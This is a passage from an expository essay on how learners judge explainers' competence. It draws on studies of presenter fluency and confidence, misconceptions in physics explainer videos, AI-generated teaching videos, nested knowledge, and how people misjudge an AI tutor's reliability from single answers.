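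Students' end-of-course ratings may also depend a good deal on a professor's general manner. In *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal filmed professors in 67 courses and showed judges nine-second clips that did not reveal what the professors were saying. The judges' ratings of these clips predicted students' end-of-course evaluations of the teaching.

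### Confidence and exposed errors

Confidence and fluency are separate cues, though they often occur together. A lecturer can speak haltingly while claiming to be certain, or explain smoothly why nobody knows the answer. The instructor-fluency experiments varied both at once, since the fluent version also sounded more confident.

Listeners tend to assume that a speaker who sounds more certain knows more, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the better-calibrated one and to think the overconfident adviser knew more.

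Assuming that confident speakers are competent is reasonable as long as they are well *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Listeners also revise this assumption when they learn that a confident speaker was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, had participants judge witnesses whose testimony turned out to contain an error. The error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than if the witness had been unsure of it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a confident one.

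A presenter's confidence helps learners decide which statements to trust only if it varies with accuracy. Suppose two presenters each make ten statements about confidence intervals and get two wrong. The first sounds certain about all ten, so the tone doesn't help a learner find the mistakes. The second expresses doubt about three statements, including both mistakes, and is right about the other seven. The two are equally competent, but a learner can safely rely on the second presenter's confident statements.

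Learners need attention as well as information to notice when an explainer's confidence doesn't match their accuracy. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) found that adults marked down informants for this mismatch, while children of five and six did not. Adults also became worse at using this information while doing a second task. Struggling to follow a first lecture on statistics is similar to doing a second task, so a learner may miss the mismatch there too.

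Learners correct their trust in a confident explainer only when an error comes to light. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate their advice had been. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were right. People also made less effort to check an adviser who seemed confident.

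Confidence is especially attractive to someone who is bluffing, because it makes people more likely to believe them and less likely to find them out. A student who hears a wrong definition stated firmly in a video has no particular reason to look it up. Even if the student reads the right definition a year later, they may not remember who taught the wrong one, and so may trust the presenter's next video just as much.

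People can still prefer a confident-looking speaker after seeing that the confidence was unjustified. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their overconfidence in words with people who conveyed it through their bearing. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. Once participants saw how each person had performed, they thought worse of those who had made overconfident statements than of the cautious people, but they still preferred those who had only looked confident to the cautious people. A firm voice and an upright posture don't commit the speaker to a definite claim, so people have less to hold against the speaker later.

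### Whether fluent people know more

The experiments had one person read the same script in two ways, so by design the delivery carried no information about the speaker's knowledge (a likelihood ratio of 1). They show how strongly people respond to delivery under those conditions. They can't show whether fluent lecturers outside the laboratory tend to know more, so fluency may still be a useful cue there.

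There are good reasons to expect some connection between fluent delivery and competence. A lecturer who has explained confidence intervals to twenty classes will probably do it more smoothly than one who learned the topic last night, and careful preparation can improve both delivery and content. Carpenter and colleagues allow for this possibility. Among studies comparing student ratings with results on exams set by someone other than the instructor, some found a positive relationship, some found none, and one found a negative one. But those exams measured what students learned, which depends on more than the lecturer's competence.

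The term-long survey is also inconclusive. All 14 instructors were psychology graduate students using the same textbook, so they probably differed less in knowledge than people who post statistics videos do. None of these studies counted how many of the lecturers' statements were true, so learners can't use them to calculate how reliably fluent, confident delivery indicates competence.

Rehearsal weakens any connection between fluent delivery and competence. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology points to the long training behind TED talks as a sign that charisma can be learned. A presenter can therefore deliver a script better without knowing more about the subject. Smooth answers to unexpected questions are better evidence of competence. Hesitation in unrehearsed speech can also hint at which parts of an explanation to check, as when a teacher explains averages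 easily but stumbles over confidence intervals.

An AI tutor's wrong answers can be as smooth as its right ones, so the student loses most of these hints. Long answers or statements of confidence may impress learners for equally poor reasons.

A learner choosing between two equally accurate videos should probably still take the livelier one. In one of Witherby and Carpenter's two experiments, students who watched the fluent version said they would be more likely to keep watching the lectures if they were taking the course. But rejecting a halting lecturer as ignorant is often a mistake. In most of the experiments with Carpenter's scripts, students learned about as much from the bad performance as from the good one.

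### Explaining it back before rating the explainer

The simplest protection is to take a short test from memory before judging the explainer. The statistics student can close the video, write two or three sentences on what "95% confidence" means and why, and then check them against what the presenter said. This will often reveal gaps in understanding that the smooth delivery had hidden. Carpenter and colleagues recommend this kind of *retrieval practice* and cite studies in which it made students' predictions of their own scores more accurate.

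It also helps for students to predict a test score. A student who asks "Did I learn a lot?" may answer based on how pleasant the lesson was, whereas "How many of ten questions would I get right tomorrow?" directs attention to the material. In Witherby and Carpenter's experiments, fluent delivery raised students' general sense that they had learned but did not significantly raise the test scores they predicted. Fluent delivery can still raise predictions, as the calico-cat video showed, so the student should compare the predicted score with a real attempt.

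A listener who tries to write down the argument of a lecture like Dr Fox's will find little to write, or will notice that two of the points contradict each other. Writing down the argument won't reveal a mistake that is clear and consistent. The student who watched the statistics video may be able to repeat its wrong definition fluently from memory. To catch the error, the student has to compare the definition with a source outside the video, such as a statistics textbook.

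## Judging an explainer video

Besides the presenter's manner, the statistics student watching an online video can consider how professional the production is, how the presenter words things, which platform hosts the video, its view and like counts, and the comments. But the student can't ask the presenter a question and judge the reply. Anyone can upload an explanation to YouTube, and usually no school or publisher has checked the lesson.

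*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) describes a video about force from the German channel simpleclub. One of the video's examples is a car that has "a lot of force", which wrongly suggests that objects can store force. In physics, a force acts on an object and changes its motion. By June 2021, the video had nearly 600,000 views, and 98% of its 7,594 ratings were likes. One viewer commented that it was much better than their teacher's explanation.

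### Two videos about force

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos to test how a wrong explanation affects beginners. Their 149 participants were first-semester students at a German university training to teach in primary schools. Most had taken no physics in their last three years of school. The researchers randomly assigned 80 of them to a correct video and 69 to one that taught two common misconceptions: that a moving object needs a force to keep it going, and that the object stores this force inside itself.

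Both videos lasted a little over two minutes and had the same stick figures, the same narrator and language of similar difficulty. Both used the example of a golf ball that comes to a stop. In the correct video, friction slows the ball down, while in the other it stops because it has used up its stored force.

Students answered nine questions before and after watching the video. Each question had two correct options and two that fitted the misconceptions. After watching, students also rated how much they agreed that the video was scientifically correct and well explained, that they now understood force, and that they didn't need to learn more about it.

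| Average score | Wrong video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.34, then 0.65 | 0.33, then 0.35 |
| Correct ideas, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.48, then 0.50 | 0.45, then 0.63 |
| Belief in having understood (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Students who saw the wrong video nearly doubled their misconception score and learned almost nothing correct. Yet they were as convinced as the other group that they had watched a good explanation and understood it. Psychologists call this mistaken belief an *illusion of understanding*. A student could not have used the feeling of having understood to tell which video was wrong.

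The students who saw the correct video may have been too confident as well. They scored only 0.63 on the correct ideas, but their belief that they had understood was close to the maximum. These results may not apply to videos students come across on YouTube, because students may trust a video more when they see it as part of a university study.

### Why a mistake can sound right

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the wrong video to be more convincing than the correct one because the misconceptions match everyday experience. A bicycle slows down when the rider stops pedalling, as if it had run out of force. To accept Newton's account, a viewer has to believe that friction slows the bicycle and that, without friction, it would keep going at the same speed with no force. Everyday language adds to the problem, since German speakers use *Kraft*, the word for force, almost interchangeably with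 the words for power and energy.

The results did not confirm this prediction, since belief was equally strong in both groups. Familiarity may still have helped make the mistake seem as plausible as the truth. The presenter's wrong reading of "95% confidence" has a similar advantage because it answers the question people naturally ask, which is how likely the true figure is to lie in this particular interval. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer caution that misconceptions further from everyday life might be less convincing.

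A correct video can also leave wrong ideas in place. Derek Muller, a physics educator who later created the YouTube channel Veritasium, asked students about situations such as a ball flying through the air. According to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning*, they scored about 6 out of 26. Muller then showed them a lecture-style video that contained the information they needed, and they did about as badly as before. They called the video "clear" and "easy to understand" and were highly confident in their answers. Some told him they hadn't needed to pay much attention because they already knew how such things worked.

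Muller made another video in which an actor playing a student voiced the common misconceptions and a teacher corrected them. Scores rose to almost 12 out of 26, still less than half. Students reported more mental effort and called this video "confusing".

The dialogue may have helped because it brought up the misconceptions or just because two people were talking. To find out which, Muller, Bewes and colleagues, in *Saying the wrong thing*, randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four versions of a lesson on Newton's laws: a plain lecture, a lecture with interesting extra information, a lecture that stated and refuted common misconceptions, or a dialogue in which a student and tutor discussed the same material. They concluded that including misconceptions improves learning.

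Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's students did learn from a clear, correct video, perhaps because the test closely matched what the narrator had said. Even so, Muller's results are a reason not to reject a video just because it is hard to follow.

Another useful cue is whether a presenter warns about common misconceptions. One who says, "You may think there's a 95% chance that the true figure is in this interval, but that's wrong," clearly hasn't made that mistake, because someone who held the misconception wouldn't know to warn others about it. The cue is easier to fake now that an AI can list the common mistakes in any school subject, but it still helps if the explanation of why the idea is wrong makes sense.

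### Wording, enthusiasm and sincerity

Research on health information has tested several other cues that viewers might use. In *Investigating the Role of Communication for Information Seekers' Trust-Related Evaluations*, Zimmermann and Jucks (2018) showed 124 people a video about nutrition myths. The presenter either spoke in the first person, as YouTubers often do, or avoided it. Some participants saw the video on YouTube and others on Moodle, a platform for academic courses.

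Neither the wording nor the platform affected how credible people found the information. The presenter seemed more benevolent when speaking in the first person, but did not seem more trustworthy on an academic platform. Participants found information more credible when the evidence clearly confirmed or refuted a myth than when it was ambiguous. This may be a sensible response to weak evidence, but it also benefits presenters who sound more certain than they should.

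Enthusiastic wording can make an explainer less convincing. König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, had 270 German students read an answer in an online health forum about combining brain scans with AI. One version added enthusiastic remarks, such as calling the method "ingenious" and a result "groundbreaking". Its readers found the author less knowledgeable and more manipulative, and the information less credible. The remarks also made the author seem less sincere and well-meaning when he introduced himself as a scientist, but not when he introduced himself as a lobbyist.

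This seems to conflict with the Dr Fox experiments, in which a lecturer got better ratings when he spoke in a lively way. The difference may be that enthusiasm in a written answer about a controversial technology comes across as advertising, while a lively speaker mainly keeps people's attention. König and Jucks tested only a written post, so enthusiasm in a video might have a different effect.

Teenagers also notice whether a presenter seems sincere. *Young People's Experiences and Perceptions of YouTuber-Produced Health Content* (Harris, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) draws on seven focus groups with 85 people aged 13 to 18 in north-west England. One 14-year-old boy found a slow, unedited talk to the camera more sincere than a video full of effects. Others relied on a YouTuber's tone of voice or having watched the same person for a long time. They suspected hidden advertising when someone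 was relentlessly positive about a product or sounded scripted.

These may be reasonable ways to spot a paid promotion, but they help little in judging competence. A sincere YouTuber can be wrong, and unedited video is very easy to imitate. One boy aged 13 or 14 argued that YouTubers who had been through an illness would have done their research, so they were probably right. Harris and colleagues suspect that trust and familiarity made it harder for younger viewers to judge accuracy.

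A 14-year-old girl had a better reason to trust the YouTube exercises she had used to treat a sprained ankle, because a doctor later told her she had done them perfectly.

### What views and likes are worth

Like the learner, most people who like a video probably can't check its explanation, and many may have found it only because it was already popular, so their likes may not be independent recommendations. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer report that a 2016 analysis of physics videos by Kulgemeyer and Peters found that neither likes nor views reflected how well the videos explained their subject.

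*'How to Botox' on YouTube*, a study of beauty influencers, found that videos mentioning relevant training or qualifications tended to get fewer likes, possibly because viewers preferred personal experience to expert advice. If the same were true of school subjects, a video's popularity would be a warning sign rather than just uninformative.

The two studies measured different things, and neither tested accuracy directly. A presenter can explain a wrong idea well, and a highly qualified presenter may never mention a degree. The physics result is the better guide for someone learning a school subject, and it suggests giving likes and views almost no weight. A specific objection in the comments is more useful than the number of likes, because the learner can look up the disputed point.

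In Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's experiment, students were about equally impressed by a correct video and one with misconceptions. This offers little support for their suggestion that learners may rate videos with misconceptions higher, leading platforms to show them to more people. But even equal ratings would mean that likes can't be used to tell good explanations from bad ones.

The results from health videos may apply only partly to school subjects. A viewer looking for health advice has good reason to worry about sponsors, and may want to hear from someone who has had the same illness. Neither matters much in a lesson on confidence intervals, so a presenter's apparent sincerity probably deserves less weight there. School subjects also mostly have agreed answers, and a student who learns something wrong may find out in an exam. But viewers who can't check the content may be just as tempted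 to judge the presenter instead, whichever kind of video they are watching.

### Videos made with AI

A well-produced video used to show at least that someone had spent time on it. *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos* (Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues, 2025) reports that short videos made by hand for a management course took roughly 16 to 28 hours each, while AI versions made in 2023 took three or four hours on average. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the scripts, and another program turned a single photograph of each teacher into a talking avatar.

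The researchers had 447 adults in the United States watch four videos, alternating between human-made and AI-generated ones, and then take a test with three questions on each. People got an average of 1.24 questions right for each human-made video and 1.23 for each AI-generated one. They rated the human-made videos slightly higher, at 4.17 out of 5 compared with 4.03.

How much people liked the videos was unrelated to their test scores. Those who said they were already familiar with the topics tended to give higher ratings but score slightly worse. The teaching staff had checked the AI's scripts for made-up information, so the experiment shows that people can learn from AI-generated videos that humans have checked, but not whether viewers would notice mistakes in unchecked ones.

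Other experiments have produced similar results. *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors* found no difference in students' performance, although students described the artificial instructor as distracting and uncomfortable to watch. In *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* (2026), an avatar and a human presented the same script about fuel cells. The 13 engineering students preferred the human, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned from the first video they saw. Thirteen students are far too few to show that the formats are equally good, but the paper cites a review of 15 earlier studies that supports the same pattern.

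People don't always prefer a human presenter. In a study that Patterson describes, students preferred personalised AI videos to generic ones presented by a human.

These experiments measured learning and preferences, so they provide much less evidence about trust. *The Reel Deal* (2025) notes that little is known about whether learners trust short AI-generated videos. People might trust these videos less because they look artificial, or the videos might now look realistic enough that people trust them as much as any other.

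AI also makes a familiar face less informative. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), a review of AI-generated teaching in online courses, cites reports of synthetic copies of instructors that teach in several languages using cloned voices and matching lip movements. It mentions impersonation and misrepresentation among the risks. A student who trusts a video because a well-known statistician appears in it now also needs to know whether the statistician approved the script.

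### Working on a task afterwards

Explaining a lesson back can reveal gaps that a fluent presenter has hidden. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025), which appeared in the *International Journal of Science Education* in 2026, reports two experiments on whether a task after a video has a similar benefit. The participants were future primary school teachers, who watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy.

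In the first experiment, 88 students then had 30 minutes to apply the ideas in the video to new situations, such as a car driving up a hill. Their belief that they had understood fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a scale where 5 was the strongest. The 96 students who only watched the video scored 3.59. But the task did not improve students' knowledge, since the two groups scored 0.49 and 0.50 out of 1 on a test about energy.

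Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer argue that the task also made students' beliefs more accurate. Belief correlated with knowledge at 0.36 in the task group and 0.21 in the other group, but with so few students, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Among the half of students who knew least, belief did not correlate significantly with knowledge in either group. The task seems to have made beginners more modest without helping them judge how well they had understood.

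Some of the drop in belief may have occurred because the researchers left the questions about the video's clarity out of the questionnaire after the task. The second experiment suggests that this doesn't explain the whole drop. One group applied the ideas to new situations, while another only repeated and explained what was in the video. Both groups answered the same questions afterwards, but belief fell more in the first group (from 3.57 to 3.21) than in the second (from 3.70 to 3.53).

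About a month later, belief and knowledge correlated at 0.50 among the 31 remaining students who had done either task, and hardly at all among the 17 who had only watched the video. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer take this as evidence of a lasting benefit. But more than half of the students had dropped out by then, and the video-only group had known less from the start. That group's average belief had also fallen to 2.49, well below both task groups, so its members no longer thought they had understood the topic particularly well. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that they had kept their illusion of understanding.

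The energy video was correct, so these experiments can't show whether a task would expose a wrong explanation. The earlier experiment on force suggests that it may not. Both videos in that experiment ended with a task, to explain why a bicycle speeds up when it goes downhill, and students had about five minutes to think about it. Those who had seen the wrong video were still as confident afterwards as the others. People can often apply a misconception to everyday examples without meeting a problem, which is partly why misconceptions persist.

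A task is more likely to expose a mistake if the wrong explanation leads to an impossible answer. Suppose two polls taken in the same week put support for the new tax at 48 to 54 percent and 55 to 61 percent, each with 95% confidence, which is unusual but can happen by chance. By the presenter's definition, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in each range. It can't lie in both, so the two chances can't add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to 190%. Few beginners would think of this example, and a presenter who believes the wrong definition is unlikely to raise it. The student would do better to look for exercises with worked answers in a statistics textbook.

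## Inferring how much someone knows from a few statements

Views, likes and a smooth manner are weak evidence of competence. What an explainer knows is better evidence, and even beginners can use it. A person who knows almost no astronomy can guess that someone who can explain quasars also knows which planet is closest to the sun. It is much less certain that someone who knows the closest planet can explain quasars.

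In *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025) measured how well people can guess what else a stranger knows from one correct answer. Each of their 848 American participants worked on one theme: superheroes, American history or astronomy. They learned that a stranger had answered one question correctly, and estimated how many people in 100 would have known the answer. Then they guessed which of the other 14 questions the stranger had also got right. After doing this for five strangers, participants answered all 15 questions themselves.

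Given a single answer, 49% of participants estimated the answerer's score out of 15 to within two points, compared with 23% by chance. The least knowledgeable 30% did almost as well, at 46%, although those in the American history group had answered only one of the 15 questions correctly on average. Participants' averaged estimates were more accurate, correlating at 0.86 with the real scores, and at 0.75 among the least knowledgeable. A lone learner can't expect that accuracy, because averaging partly cancels out individual errors.

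### Nested knowledge

These guesses work because knowledge is *nested*, meaning that people who know a field's rare facts usually know the common ones too, and people who know only a few facts mostly know common ones. The idea comes from ecology, where places with rare species tend to have the common species as well. If knowledge were perfectly nested, the best-informed person would know everything that anyone less informed knew. Real knowledge is less orderly, but Dubourg and colleagues found more nesting in all three themes than in randomly shuffled answers. They found the same in an existing database of nearly three million answers from more than 42,000 people.

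A rare fact is therefore a much stronger cue than a common one. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 are strong in statistics. All 20 can calculate an average, but so can 70 of the other 80, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. Perhaps ten people know how to build a confidence interval by resampling the data, and nine of them are among the strong 20. That cue has a likelihood ratio of 36, and someone who shows it has a 90% chance of being strong. (These numbers are invented.)

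Dubourg and colleagues suggest several reasons why people who know rare things tend to know common ones too. Some rare knowledge depends on common knowledge, as differential geometry may depend on calculus. Textbooks and courses take learners through a subject in a similar order. People can also be looked down on for missing the basics, as an English professor who has never read Shakespeare might be. But the height of Rakaposhi, the world's 26th-highest mountain, is no harder to learn than the height of Everest, so people can learn rare facts of that kind without knowing the common ones.

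A judge also has to recognise which facts few people know. Participants were fairly good at this, though nobody knows how. They may have gone by how familiar the words were, since a question about Batman sounds easier than one about Aquaman. Dubourg and colleagues expect people who have never heard of superheroes to be worse at this. A student in the first weeks of a statistics course may be in a similar position. A textbook's contents page would help the student, because it shows roughly the order in which topics are taught.

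Knowing hard material is weaker evidence of knowing easier material when the two belong to different subjects, so a presenter's knowledge of astronomy is poor evidence of how much statistics they know. Even within a subject, knowing hard material doesn't rule out common mistakes. Someone who can explain resampling may still repeat the popular misreading of "95% confidence".

The biggest limitation for learners is that the participants knew the stranger's answer was right, while a student listening to an unfamiliar presenter doesn't know whether the presenter is right. Dubourg and colleagues also warn that people can now easily pick up rare facts without learning the basics, and a presenter can get an advanced-sounding remark from an AI in seconds.

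### Specific details, true and false

In an earlier experiment, judges had to work out for themselves what was true. For *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) had 100 people describe pictures on subjects such as basketball, classic rock and famous authors, then answer 30 multiple-choice questions on each subject. The judges, another 160 people, read descriptions by two of these writers and decided which writer had scored higher.

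With one description from each writer, the judges were right 65% of the time, and with twelve they were right 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A 30-question test measures knowledge imperfectly, so the practical ceiling was about 79%, which is how often two writers' scores on half of the questions could predict who did better on the other half. Judges who knew the subject tended to do better, but the correlation was modest (0.23).

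More knowledgeable writers gave more specific details but did not clearly use more words. Those who scored above 90% on the questions averaged 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 among those who scored below 50%. False details also counted as specific. For example, one writer correctly identified a picture of Stephen King but credited him with *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote, and this counted as two specific statements. Overall, about 14% of specific statements were false.

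Bower and colleagues fitted one equation to predict which of two writers, A and B, really knew more, and another to predict which one the judges would choose. With the constants left out, they are:

log-odds that A knows more = 0.22 × (A's specific statements − B's) − 0.26 × (A's false statements − B's)

log-odds that a judge chooses A = 0.32 × (A's specific statements − B's) − 0.36 × θ × (A's false statements − B's)

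Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.22 to them multiplies the odds by e^0.22, or about 1.25. The judge's own knowledge, θ, is measured as the share of questions on the subject that the judge answered correctly. Bower and colleagues use values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 to illustrate low, medium and high knowledge.

A false detail enters each equation twice, once as a specific statement and once as a false one. Its effect on the log-odds that A really knows more is 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04. Its effect on a judge with low knowledge is 0.32 − 0.36 × 0.5 = +0.14. The table converts these sums into changes in the odds:

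| One more statement by A | Odds that A really knows more | Odds that a low-knowledge judge chooses A | Medium-knowledge judge | High-knowledge judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True detail | up 25% | up 38% | up 38% | up 38% |
| False detail | down 4% | up 15% | up 5% | no real change |

The 4% drop is small enough that, given the margins of error, false details may not lower the odds at all. They were practically useless as evidence of knowledge, but judges who knew little gave them nearly half the weight of true ones. If two writers start out even and writer A adds five false details, then according to the equations A has a 45% chance of actually knowing more, but a 67% chance of seeming more knowledgeable to a judge who knows little.

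Most of these writers supplied fewer than five false details, so the last calculation extrapolates beyond most of the data. The second equation also assumes that judges' sensitivity to falsehood starts at zero and rises linearly with their knowledge. The 15% figure depends partly on this assumption, so a complete beginner could be somewhat easier or harder to impress than it suggests.

Counting details was still a sensible strategy in this experiment because most details were true and the writers had little reason to bluff. Their instructions were to describe a picture in general terms if they knew nothing specific about it. But a presenter who wants to seem expert has good reason to add details, and invented ones will mislead the people who can't detect them, who are also the people who most need a teacher.

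An AI tutor can produce any amount of detail on request. Bower and colleagues point out that AI search engines often give fluent, informative-looking answers that contain unsupported statements. The statistics student should therefore look up any name, date or formula and give the explainer credit for it only if it is correct.

### Judging an AI by one answer

Even a correct detail may be weaker evidence of broader knowledge when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. People who know the harder parts of a subject usually know the easier parts too, partly because they learn the basics first. A language model learns from a large collection of text that is not arranged as a course, so questions that are hard for people may be easy for the model, and vice versa.

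Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, compared how hard 414 multiple-choice maths problems were for people and for the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. The problems were written for pupils from the fourth grade to the end of high school. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people.

Participants expected ChatGPT's performance to follow a human pattern, putting its chance of success at around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They therefore trusted it too much on the easiest problems and too little on the hardest. When they saw its answer to another problem, they raised their estimates more after a success if the problem was hard, and lowered them more after a failure if it was easy. This is a good way to judge a pupil, but it misled people about this version of ChatGPT.

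Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of questions. They use the term *human generalization function* for how people use an AI's right and wrong answers to judge how it will do on other questions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples from 79 sets of test questions.

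For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. They evidently don't assume that an AI which can do one thing can do everything. When they did generalise, they could be wrong. After a model correctly worked out an economic quantity, some people became more confident that it would solve a simple arithmetic problem, but Llama-2, a 2023 model, got the arithmetic wrong.

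Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why a more capable model can serve its users worse. One program can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler, single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first program only arithmetic. When they see the second solve a multivariable problem, they trust it with all their mathematics and get wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

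They then estimated how well eight real models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 did best when a right and a wrong answer mattered equally. It did worst when users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, though all eight scores were within 0.013 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers predicted people's beliefs with a small language model trained on the survey, and didn't observe anyone choosing how to use the eight models. The ranking also matters less than the mechanism because those models are now several generations old.

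### Reactions to easy and hard mistakes

Presenting an AI as human-like may strengthen these expectations. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people decide 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI, and showed them the result each time. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% right, against 66% for the AI) and much worse on the hard ones (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an anonymous "black box". An AI tutor with a friendly name may likewise lead students to expect human strengths and weaknesses.

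People can also lose trust in a good system because its mistakes look strange. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, about 900 current or expecting parents saw a parenting chatbot give useless answers. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might have, while the other saw equally useless answers that no reasonable person would give. Later, 49% of the first group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Most of the chatbot's answers to real users were very helpful.

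A newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker reaction. In it, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly.

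More errors led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI a little more. An exploratory analysis also found lower bids after five failures on easy diagrams among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

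The two projects conflict less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants updated their beliefs about maths problems after seeing a single answer, while Anthis and colleagues showed people ten attempts and then a summary of the results. Those failures were all at one end of the scale, so the pattern was easy to spot. The average bids also combine easy and hard diagrams. Someone who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams might sensibly bid less for those and more for the hard ones, and the average would not show this. The result gives some hope that people can learn an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they see enough examples, but a student rarely gets a marked list of a tutor's answers.

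Trust can also spread from one kind of work to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every item. For every 10 points higher they rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task they revised their ratings in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

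Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake because the three tasks were unrelated. Outside the laboratory, a little carry-over may be reasonable, since a newer model is often better at many things. The slow correction is more worrying for learners. A student who was delighted with a tutor's help on an essay may trust the tutor too much in the first statistics lesson, where no correct answer appears after each explanation.

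### What newer models change

Present models make far fewer mistakes overall than ChatGPT 3.5 did, and the best of them would have little trouble with the school maths problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's test. The problems they get wrong also partly overlap with the ones people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared humans and models on deliberately confusing computer code. The accuracy of small models trained to reason step by step correlated with human accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models showed almost no correlation.

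A correlation of that size allows many exceptions. In the Dutch puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong. In other cases, people outperform the models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes visual tasks, such as counting separate regions or tangled loops in a picture, on which three people averaged 96.1% and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%.

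*BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 common-sense questions that its designers meant to be trivially easy for people, though they didn't test this. All eight models tested answered the same ten questions correctly every time and failed the same three every time, and some of these successes and failures shared a category. Both tests were designed to find weaknesses, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary student would run into one. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses.

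The most direct evidence on nesting comes from *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), which tested 30 publicly downloadable AI models on quiz questions that people wrote for other people. Each question was marked as suitable for beginners, intermediate players or experts. All 30 models knew the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four knew what is on the heroine's pin in *The Hunger Games*. People's scores fell gradually as the questions on a topic got harder. On topics that a model knew poorly, its scores were similarly low at every level, from beginner to expert.

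The human side of that comparison was only a pilot study, and the models were much smaller than those behind the leading AI tutors. Nesting still seems to hold in part, since a model that knows little about a topic also does badly on its rare facts. But a learner can't assume that a model that knows an obscure fact also knows the famous ones, whether in the same topic or another.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI can be very good on average while its reliability on a particular question remains hard to infer. Suppose a tutor gets 98% of statistics questions right, and its mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find the questions. After it solves an advanced problem, the chance that it will answer a simple one correctly is still 98%. A student is right to expect a good answer because of the tutor's overall accuracy, not because it solved the advanced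 problem.

A tutor that is accurate on one kind of task may be much less accurate on another. One that explains the theory of confidence intervals perfectly might still miscount the points on a graph, a task the student could do without help. It therefore makes sense to check ordinary answers of the kind the student plans to rely on.

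## Checking credentials, agreement and citations

A student who can't judge a tutor's answer directly can look for someone who vouches for it. A degree, a matching answer from a second explainer, and a citation all depend on another person's word. They help only if that person knows the subject and has done some checking of their own.

### What a degree certifies

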